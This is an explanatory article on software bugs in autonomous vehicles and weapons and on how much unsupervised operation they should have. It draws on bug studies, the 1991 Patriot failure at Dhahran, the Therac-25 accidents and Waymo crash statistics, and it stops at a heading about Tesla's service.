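# Software bugs in autonomous weapons and vehicles, and how long and how far they should run unsupervised

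## Bugs, autonomy and supervision: the basic ideas

A software bug is a mistake in a computer program or in its design. Autonomous vehicles and weapons use software to sense their surroundings and to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, so a bug can injure people before anyone notices it. Engineers, regulators, armed forces and campaigners disagree about how long and how far these machines should run unsupervised.

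Suppose a program calculates that the nearest obstacle is 40 metres away when it is really 4 metres away. If the program only shows the figure on a screen, somebody can look up and see that it is wrong. If the program controls a driverless car, the car keeps its speed and hits the obstacle, because no person checks the figure before the car acts on it.

Bugs with both sorts of consequence occur in the same driving program. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 repairs to Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The symptoms they list range from wrong output on a display to wrong speed, wrong lane position and wrong behaviour at traffic lights.

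### Faults, triggers and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a wrong line of code; "bug" is an everyday word for it. An error is the wrong value or state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure happens when the error affects the system's external behavior and the system stops doing what it should, such as when a car steers, brakes or accelerates wrongly.

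A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition, the trigger, makes it active. For example, a programmer might write a braking program using the friction of dry asphalt and forget about wet asphalt. The fault has no effect while the roads are dry. The first heavy rain triggers it, the program computes too short a stopping distance (the error), and the car stops too late (the failure). If a separate emergency system brakes in time, the error still occurs but does not lead to a failure.

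Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive. Rare combinations of the program's internal state and outside inputs trigger them, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. Some systems detect their own failures and raise a warning that a supervisor can react to. When a failure is unsignalled, the system appears to be working normally until the effects show.

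### What people call a bug

Coding errors are the clearest case. Chen and colleagues reproduce one repair to a program that should have discarded its perception data once it was too old. The code checked the age of the right data but then cleared a different set, so the stale data stayed in use. The programmers fixed the bug by changing one variable name.

Requirements can be wrong even when the code implements them correctly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention a driving system that was subject to a safety recall because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, against traffic law. Requirements can also be incomplete. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a highway driving function that cannot handle uncommon road signs because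 its specification never included them.

Errors in learned components are harder to classify as bugs. A neural network learns to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post by training on large numbers of examples, rather than following rules written by a programmer. When it gets one wrong, there may be no faulty line of code to find. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) cite research in which image-recognition software labelled a lion as a library after a change to the photograph that was too slight for a human to notice.

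Whether these are all "bugs" depends on whom one asks. Car-safety engineers use two standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, meaning departures from the design intent, and Koopman and Widen observe that it implicitly treats a vehicle as safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It calls their causes "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification and technical limits such as the range of a radar. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) puts the weaknesses of AI components mainly under ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 covers them poorly. An engineer who follows these standards would therefore not call the lion and the library a malfunction.

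Researchers who count bugs in public code use the word "bug" broadly. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in which Tang and colleagues sorted 235 bugs into five groups, including one for neural-network "model bugs". Avižienis and colleagues also count a bad specification as a fault, because they judge failure by what the system ought to do and not by its written description. The broad usage suits a discussion of harm, because a car that meets its specification can still hit a pedestrian. The narrow usage, which counts only departures from the specification, still matters to lawyers and regulators, because a rule that covers only malfunctions would not apply to such a car.

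### Where a fault can enter the loop

Autonomous machines repeat a "sense-think-act" cycle, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Driving software splits the "think" step into interpreting and planning, which makes faults easier to locate.

An autonomous system first collects readings from cameras, radar and other sensors. These readings can be misleading even when every part works properly. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) mentions radar "ghosts", which are detections of objects that do not exist, and direct sunlight that blinds a camera.

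Interpreting software then turns the readings into a picture of the surroundings and predicts how each object will move. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software ignored the back half, so the robotaxi drove into it.

Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and the rolling stops at stop signs belong to this stage. When Chen and colleagues sorted the repairs by purpose rather than by the form of the code change, path planning had the largest share, 22.9%. That figure is high largely because of Autoware, where the share was 27.3%, compared with 9.2% in Apollo. It counts only repairs confined to a single file, so it shows where developers fix code but is weak evidence of where the most dangerous bugs are.

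In the last stage, control software converts the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and throttle. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures of content from failures of timing, such as a correct braking command that arrives a second late.

Errors pass from one stage of the loop to the next. If the interpreting software misses a pedestrian, the planning software receives data showing an empty road, so it correctly plans to drive on. Investigators may see that the vehicle failed to brake and then trace the fault to the interpreting software, two stages earlier. *DriveFuzz* (2022) presents a tool that searches for bugs by varying simulated traffic. The paper reports 34 bugs in two driving programs and the simulator, with misbehaviour arising in sensing, perception, planning and actuation.

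Weapons go through the same stages. A loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, circles over an area and picks up radio signals. Its software compares them with stored radar signatures, selects a match and steers the weapon into the source of the signal. If a stored signature also matched a civilian radar, the fault would be in the interpreting stage, and the later stages would carry out the attack even though they were working correctly. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that automatic target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, which also make it harder for a self-driving car to perceive its surroundings.

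### In, on and out of the loop

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. Engineers have tried to separate "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines by their sophistication, but the ICRC finds no clear technical line between the last two. A more practical approach is to look at the human's role in operating the machine.

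With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. UN rules on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, distinguish manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system initiates. A lane change that waits for the driver's confirmation has a human in the loop. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is an example among weapons. Once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final call to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis from Just Security.

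A human on the loop watches the system and can override it. If a driver-assistance system starts a lane change itself while the driver supervises, the driver is on the loop. UNECE (2024), the UN commission behind the rules for these vehicles, stresses that such systems support a driver and do not replace one. Air-defence systems are the usual military example. Phalanx, a short-range system, can fire at incoming missiles by itself while an operator supervises. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs to know what is happening, have enough time to step in, and have a means of doing so, such as a radio link or a switch.

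When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes close to defining this in law for cars. Under section 1, which did not take effect when the Act became law, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A robotaxi would qualify if it had no safety driver and nobody monitoring it remotely for that purpose. A comparable weapon is the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and finds and destroys radars on its own.

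A single weapon can move between these positions. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, though its users reportedly keep the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends both on a weapon's technical capacity to act alone and on the choice to let it do so. An armed force can therefore reduce supervision by changing a rule, without changing the software. American doctrine may be moving towards less supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says that revised targeting guidance describes an expected shift from human-in-the-loop systems to ones in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

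### How much is unsupervised?

A machine runs unsupervised when nobody is both watching it and able to step in before harm occurs. Almost every automated machine does this for some time. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres each second, so if its driver needs two seconds to take over, it travels about 56 metres unsupervised. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows for a longer gap, because a car may issue a "transition demand" telling the person in charge to take control within a set period. Ministers must aim to ensure that the car drives safely throughout that period and responds safely if the person never takes control.

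Time, distance and the number of actions all measure the size of the gap, and a system can be high on one and low on another. A landmine stays in place and explodes once, but it may wait for years. An air-defence gun in automatic mode also stays in place, but it can fire many times within minutes. A loitering weapon may search a wide area for a single attack, and Boulanin and Verbruggen note that people fix the time, the area and the types of target in advance. A robotaxi is high on all three measures, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed it.

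These measures matter because they determine exposure, meaning how much opportunity there is for a fault to cause harm. Suppose a fault's trigger occurs at random, on average once every 10,000 miles. If a person checks the vehicle after 10 miles, the chance that the trigger has already occurred is about 0.1%. That chance rises to nearly 10% after 1,000 miles and about 63% after 10,000 miles. The number of actions a system can take between checks also matters, and miles and hours don't measure it. A weapon with twenty rounds can make the same mistake twenty times before anyone has seen the result of the first, whereas a weapon that can strike only once can make it once.

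### Reliability and predictability

Reliability describes how often a system fails, and predictability describes whether anyone can foresee how it will behave in particular circumstances. The ICRC illustrates the difference with the landmine. A good landmine is highly reliable because it explodes whenever enough weight presses on it. It is also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, because its mechanism is well understood. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, which concerns the outcome, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. Similarly, an anti-radar loitering weapon may home in on the right type of radar every time, but the person who launches it does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

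Removing every bug would therefore make such a weapon more reliable, but this broad unpredictability would remain. Learned components add the narrow kind as well, since their users often cannot tell how the software reached its output. Both properties also depend on the environment. A system that behaves predictably in one environment may stop doing so in another, or in the same one after conditions change, so the ICRC favours limits on task, place and time.

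The distinction helps explain why people argue differently about cars and weapons. The dispute over robotaxis is largely about reliability, because the public already accepts that a taxi company cannot foresee which pedestrians its human drivers will meet, so long as crashes are rare. A commander has to judge beforehand whether an attack would be lawful, and cannot work out from a low failure rate what a particular weapon will hit in that attack.

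### Four views and four questions

Some people think a better safety record than that of human drivers is enough. Koopman and Widen say this was the main criterion that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise promoted in their safety messages. Others would accept unsupervised machines only within limits on place, time and number of actions. Those who want a person to stay in charge of dangerous decisions think such limits are not enough by themselves. Some military planners answer that war requires weapons that can work without supervision, because combat will move too fast for human decisions or enemy jamming will cut the radio link.

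Much of the disagreement is about facts concerning the machines and the people who run them. People disagree about whether testing can show that dangerous bugs are rare enough, since the worst bugs have the rarest triggers. They also disagree about whether human supervisors notice faults in time to act, and whether limits on where and when a machine runs contain faults in practice. Other disputed questions are whether a faulty machine can reach a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop, and whether its makers can repair it before the same fault does harm again.

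## Why a bug does more harm in a machine that acts on its own

Programmers make much the same mistakes in robot software as in other software. In *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) examined 221 bugs in seven projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free toolkit for building robots, and classed 123 of them as general programming mistakes, such as typing errors, wrong arithmetic and loops that never end. "Smart software is first of all, software," the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said in a talk reported by the news site FedScoop. But a mistake has different effects when the software controls a moving machine.

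### Harm that nobody can undo

One bug in Timperley and colleagues' collection affected Kobuki, a small wheeled robot base. Its software repeatedly converted a decimal number to a whole number, losing a little precision each time. In special cases this made the robot drive in the opposite direction. In an accounts program, the same rounding error would produce a wrong total that a clerk could correct the next morning. But if the robot backs into someone and injures their leg, correcting the program doesn't undo the injury.

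A wrongly set limit can also crash a drone. *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug in PX4, an open-source autopilot. Its developers had allowed throttle values from −1 to 1, but the minimum should have been 0 because a fixed-wing drone crashes if it receives negative thrust. PX4 has 1,306 limits of this general kind, so developers have many chances to set one wrongly.

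Many drone bugs do much less harm. *Avis* (2021) sorted 215 reported bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, by their symptoms. Some had no visible effect, some caused brief jerks in flight, and the most serious made the drone crash or fly away.

### Stopping and restarting

Restarting a misbehaving office computer is usually safe because the computer does nothing while it is off. But a drone whose flight software restarts in mid-air may fall, and a car that stops suddenly in the fast lane endangers the traffic behind it. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), which presents an automated search for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, lists a PX4 command through which a stored flight plan can force the drone to disarm. Disarming is sensible on the ground, but it cuts power to the motors, so a drone flying at 100 metres would fall.

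Some bugs block the stop command. Timperley and colleagues judged that 26 of their 221 bugs left a robot unresponsive to some of its operator's commands. In one case the program did not respond to the signal to terminate, so a user could not have shut the robot down safely if it had started to behave dangerously. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, cite a robot whose control module crashed when the user tried to cancel a task. The robot kept moving even after hitting an obstacle. A frozen office program normally stops producing output, but a motor can keep running on the last command it received.

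### Feedback and delay

An autonomous machine's actions change what its sensors detect next, so one error can lead to a larger one. In one simulated crash in *DriveFuzz*, the simulator did not apply Autoware's steering commands properly. When the car strayed from its path, Autoware steered left to correct it. The correction had the wrong effect, so Autoware steered further and further left until the car crashed into a building. A real car with a steering fault could get into the same loop.

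If no one is supervising the machine, damage from a bug builds up until someone notices, and a delivery robot may be several streets from anyone responsible for it. Even someone who is watching may get false information. Timperley and colleagues found 11 bugs that hid or misreported a robot's condition, for instance by showing the wrong position on the operator's screen.

### A simple model of the harm

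Once something has triggered a fault, a rough estimate of the harm is:

*expected harm ≈ harmful actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until the machine stops*

The last term includes the time someone takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the machine. The estimate also has a ceiling, because even if nobody steps in, the machine stops doing harm when it runs out of fuel or ammunition or reaches a preset limit on its running time or number of actions.

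The first of two hypothetical machines is a gun on a ground robot. A fault makes it treat civilian cars as military trucks, and it fires at one every 30 seconds, hitting two people each time on average. It carries 20 rounds. The second is a robotaxi that fails to give way at one type of crossing. It reaches such a crossing once an hour, with a 2% chance of injuring someone each time. Its battery lasts eight hours.

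| Time until someone stops the machine | People hit by the gun | People injured by the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| 5 minutes | 20 | 0.002 |
| 5 hours | 40 (ammunition gone after 10 minutes) | 0.1 |

With unlimited ammunition, the gun would fire 600 times in five hours and hit 1,200 people. But its ammunition runs out within 15 minutes, so stopping it after that prevents no further harm. Loading only four rounds would cap the harm at eight people, however slowly the supervisor reacted. The robotaxi does not reach its maximum harm within five hours, so every hour of delay adds the same expected harm. One taxi adds little, but 1,000 taxis with the same fault would injure about 100 people in five hours.

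The five-second figure for the gun assumes that the supervisor can spot the fault before the first shot. If the first shot is also the first sign of trouble, the expected harm cannot fall below two people. All the figures also assume that something has already triggered the fault. If that happened on one mission in 1,000, the average harm with a five-hour delay would be 0.04 people per mission. That average could look acceptable to someone comparing safety records, even though 40 people would still be hit on a mission where the fault was triggered.

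In the model, the rate of harmful actions is constant. But some faults get worse the longer a machine runs, and the best-documented one killed 28 soldiers.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, and the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* adds that no American Patriot interceptor missile was fired at it. The US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to an inaccurate time calculation in the Patriot system's computer. The office's investigators read the relevant machine instructions and checked the calculation themselves, so the technical cause is well established.

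The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted that count into seconds to predict where a missile would be next. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer cut the number short to fit its registers, which held only 24 binary digits. The computer lost about one ten-millionth of a second with each tick. An hour contains 36,000 ticks, so the error was 0.0034 seconds after one hour and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

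A clock error of a third of a second matters when the target moves as fast as a Scud. After the radar first detected a possible missile, the computer calculated a "range gate", the area of sky where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. The range gate shifted by roughly the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, which GAO's figures imply was about 2,000 metres a second.

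| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width and the system could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery, the unit protecting the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached. It searched for the missile in the wrong place and never engaged it.

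The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected crews to move it after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, crews kept it in fixed positions against missiles flying at about Mach 5. A program that was adequate in one war could therefore fail in another, and two batteries running it could perform differently because one crew had restarted its computer more recently.

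The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the office in charge of the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run the system for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but did not use the data to work out when the old version would stop working. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was.

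Restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time, would have set the clock back to zero. A message giving a maximum running time of, say, eight hours would have removed most of the danger before the corrected software arrived. According to GAO, the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put the software tape in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, though nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape was still travelling within the country.

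The Dhahran failure is evidence of the risk of long running times more than of machines choosing the wrong target. The Patriot did harm by failing to act, and its crew could not have approved an engagement with a missile the computer had failed to track. In 2003 Patriots had the opposite failure and shot down friendly aircraft. Faults that grow with running time still occur. Timperley and colleagues describe a ROS library that leaked about 15 megabytes of memory a second. At that rate it would fill 16 gigabytes in about 18 minutes, so a ten-minute test could miss the crash.

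### How many bugs affect movement

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examines bugs in Apollo and Autoware. The researchers searched a history of 16,851 code changes and selected 766 accepted sets of changes with words such as "fix" or "error" in their titles or tags. Two of them independently examined each set. They found 499 bugs, of which 140, or 28%, directly affected how the car drove. Wrong speed was the most common driving symptom, with 42 cases, followed by wrong trajectories and wrong lane positions. Of the 140 bugs, 90 were in planning software.

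Many of the other bugs could not have hurt anyone. In 81 cases the software failed to build or install, which programmers would notice before any car moved, and 49 were mistakes in the documentation. Only five reports were explicitly about safety or security, but Garcia and colleagues used that label only when it was clear from the report, and they think many of the driving bugs are probably dangerous too. Another 53 bugs made part of the software crash. It is rarely clear from the reports whether the car would then have stalled or kept accelerating.

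Timperley and colleagues found a similar pattern in robots. They judged that 44 of the 221 bugs they studied, or 20%, would make a robot act wrongly, while 106 would have no meaningful effect on the robot as a whole. Where a report did not describe the robot's behaviour, they made what they call an educated guess. The two percentages come from different machines and different definitions, so the difference between them means little. Both suggest that a substantial minority of reported bugs affect what the machine physically does.

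Neither study shows how often a machine will fail on the road, because a share of bug reports doesn't give a failure rate per mile. One bug that appears at every junction matters more than ten that never appear. The code studied is also public, whereas robotaxi companies and arms manufacturers mostly keep theirs private.

Counting bugs one component at a time can miss problems in the connections between components. Chen, Chen and colleagues identified 364 such "interaction bugs" among 1,402 closed bug reports from ten ROS projects, and studied a random sample of 121. In 19% of the sample, developers had wrongly set up the connections between parts of the software. A misspelt channel name, for instance, can leave a component waiting for data that never arrives, so the robot can fail even if each component passes its own tests.

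### Faults that engineers struggle to reproduce

To be confident that they have fixed a bug, engineers normally reproduce it, change the code and check that it no longer occurs. This is harder when the bug depends on wind, temperature or a particular sensor. Wang and colleagues collected 569 bugs from 8,560 closed reports on the autopilot programs PX4 and ArduPilot, and classed 168 of them as specific to drones, meaning that their causes are rare in ordinary software or much more common in drones.

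Bug reports show how developers found the fault for 35 of the drone-specific bugs in PX4. They used flight logs for 21 of these and reproduced the bug for only three. Wang and colleagues explain that nobody can recreate a flight's surroundings exactly, and that simulators simplify them and have their own bugs. It is also hard to determine what the drone should have done, because two routes from A to B may both be correct, and a route that is right on a calm day may be wrong in a strong wind.

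Reading the code does not always reveal a bug. In one PX4 bug, the program converted a pressure reading before a temperature reading. The two lines shared no variables and looked independent, but the sensor needed the temperature result first. A developer found the mistake while working from the sensor's data sheet. Automatic scanning tools do find many other defects. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) mentions monthly scans that identified 889 in ArduPilot over four years. A scan could easily miss the pressure bug, though, and *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) notes that some drone bugs produce symptoms people can detect only in flight.

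Reproducing these bugs can be difficult, but the difficulty is easy to overstate. Wang and colleagues admit that many bug reports contain little data, which would discourage anyone from trying to reproduce them. *Avis* found that some drone bugs appear under default settings and are easy to trigger. Timperley and colleagues rebuilt the faulty version of the software for every bug in their collection so that others could study it. Some faults are still hard to reproduce, and a machine that works outdoors for long periods will trigger more of them than a desktop program does.

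### Ordinary software can kill too

Software bugs can also do serious harm in machines that don't act on their own. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, and a hospital operator started every treatment. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book on software safety.

In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads of radiation. The operator typed the wrong treatment mode, corrected it quickly and switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose reading that was far too low. She was used to harmless stops, so she pressed a key to proceed. The video and audio links to the treatment room were not working, so she could not see or hear the patient. He died five months later, and simulations suggested that he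 had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

The manufacturer's engineers spent a day testing the hospital's Therac-25 and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Each overdose happened too quickly for anyone to interrupt, but the faulty machines stayed in use for many months.

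The earlier Therac-20 had related software faults but injured nobody, because separate hardware blocked unsafe beams. The manufacturer replaced many of those safeguards with software checks on the Therac-25. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that the safety of software depends on the system around it. The contrast between robots and ordinary software is therefore less sharp. A bug is most dangerous when software directly controls something that can injure people and nothing independent checks it. Autonomous cars and weapons always meet the first condition. Running them unsupervised removes one possible check, although the operator in Tyler shows that a person without good information may be a poor check.

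The Therac-25 accidents also suggest that bug counts based on repairs to public code, though they capture plenty of coding errors, may miss dangerous situations that no developer has yet recognised as a problem. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the case as unusual because it involved coding errors. It attributes most computer-related accidents to faulty requirements, such as conditions that nobody had planned for.

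Ordinary software can also do damage faster and more widely than a single robot. OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) points to stock-market "flash crashes", in which minor bugs have cost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes. Trading programs also have feedback, because their sales move the prices they read next. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A robot has to physically reach the people it harms, but a software update sent over a network could spread a fault just as widely through a fleet of robots, which could then injure people directly.

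Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, put programming errors first among five classes of risk from AI. They argued that an autonomous system controlling something dangerous, such as a large weapons system, could pose a risk without being particularly intelligent if it lacked careful human oversight and failsafes. One remedy they suggested is a second program that continually checks whether the system behaves as its designers intended, and steps in or raises an alarm if it does not. Such a monitor could stop a faulty machine sooner, even when nobody is watching.

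But a monitor is also software, and Leveson warns that many, perhaps most, of the errors in working programs are in the error-handling code. A monitor must also respond correctly once it detects a problem. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), an article by a medical physicist, criticises the machine for not shutting itself down permanently after registering that something was very wrong. In Tyler it only paused, and the operator could restart the beam with a single key.

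## The view that a better record than human drivers is enough

People who hold this view argue that if a driverless car crashes less often than human drivers do, it should operate without a supervisor even though its software still contains bugs. Human drivers get drunk, tired and distracted, and tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year. The bugs will injure some people, they reason, but human drivers would have injured more over the same distance.

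In the statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of GHSA, the association of American state road-safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

### The cost of waiting

On this view, delay also leads to deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, who ran the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). He said in 2016 that the country couldn't "stand idly by while we wait for the perfect".

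In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled how the timing of automated cars' introduction would affect road deaths. One policy allows wide use once the cars are 10% safer than the average American driver, and the others only once they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions Kalra and Groves tried, and in the long term under all of them. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

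A simple formula shows where savings of this kind come from:

*deaths avoided per year = deaths at the human rate × share of miles that automated cars drive × their safety advantage*

Rosekind put American road deaths at 35,200 a year. Cars that drive 10% of the miles and are 10% safer than human drivers would avoid 352 deaths, while cars that drive half the miles and are 90% safer would avoid 15,840. Most of the benefit therefore comes once the cars are both common and much safer, and starting early helps mainly if it brings that stage sooner, for instance by giving companies experience on real roads.

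An early start could also delay the later stage if a shocking crash turned the public against the cars. A delay of a single year would lose 15,840 lives, as many as 45 years at the early rate would save. Two crashes have already shut down driverless programmes, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The modelled savings are a good argument against demanding perfection, but they depend on the public tolerating early mistakes.

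### Waymo's record

Kalra and Groves had to assume a safety advantage, because in 2017 no driverless fleet had driven far enough to show one. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places.

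| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file. To build the human column, Waymo's researchers took police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars used, leaving out freeways. Because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, they raised the human injury rate to account for them. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be busier.

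Each of these adjustments could favour the company. Removing the underreporting correction would lower the human injury rate to about 2.6 per million miles, but Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than that.

Chance matters more for the rarest crashes. The published figures imply 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the figures imply roughly 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024, and the interval for the reduction is much narrower, at about 79% to 85%. Neither interval accounts for error in the human benchmark.

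Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between 1,024 and 183 crashes, assuming one injured person per crash, so it also depends on the benchmark.

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, because its cars haven't driven enough miles to detect a difference. It counts crashes regardless of fault, so a single case can be hard to interpret. *Data*, an Arizona news report, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and died in hospital after the driver of another car hit him and fled.

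### What outside researchers found

Many favourable accounts of Waymo's safety rely on the company's own calculations. For example, eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that a neurosurgeon, Jonathan Slotkin, spent weeks studying Waymo's data and concluded there was a public-health case for the cars. Slotkin was an outside reader, but Waymo itself had made the comparison with human drivers.

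Teoh and colleagues studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Federal crash files include trivial contacts that no human driver would report, so the researchers read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgment, and they included doubtful cases.

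That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes that caused injury was 81% lower (95% interval 68% to 89%). The injury result is close to Waymo's own 82%, although Teoh and colleagues used a different method and did not correct for unreported human crashes. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, so they checked the company's analysis more thoroughly than its raw data.

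The result depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco crashes with those of human drivers across a wide urban area that includes Oakland, and found that Waymo had only 35% fewer. They put the human injury rate for that area at 1.27 per million miles, whereas Waymo's adjusted benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Much of the gap is probably because people crash more often on dense city streets, where the robotaxis work. If so, this outside study understated Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. In Austin, the study found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes.

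Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism of benchmarks. Critics say the average car on the road is old and may have a distracted driver, so the comparison mostly proves that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. By those figures, emergency braking would cut total crashes by around 12%, far less than Waymo's 82%.

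The reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims with Waymo and found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These newer cars did only slightly better than the human-driven fleet as a whole.

In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warns that the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 separate incidents before they could start reading them, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

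### Tesla's unsupervised service

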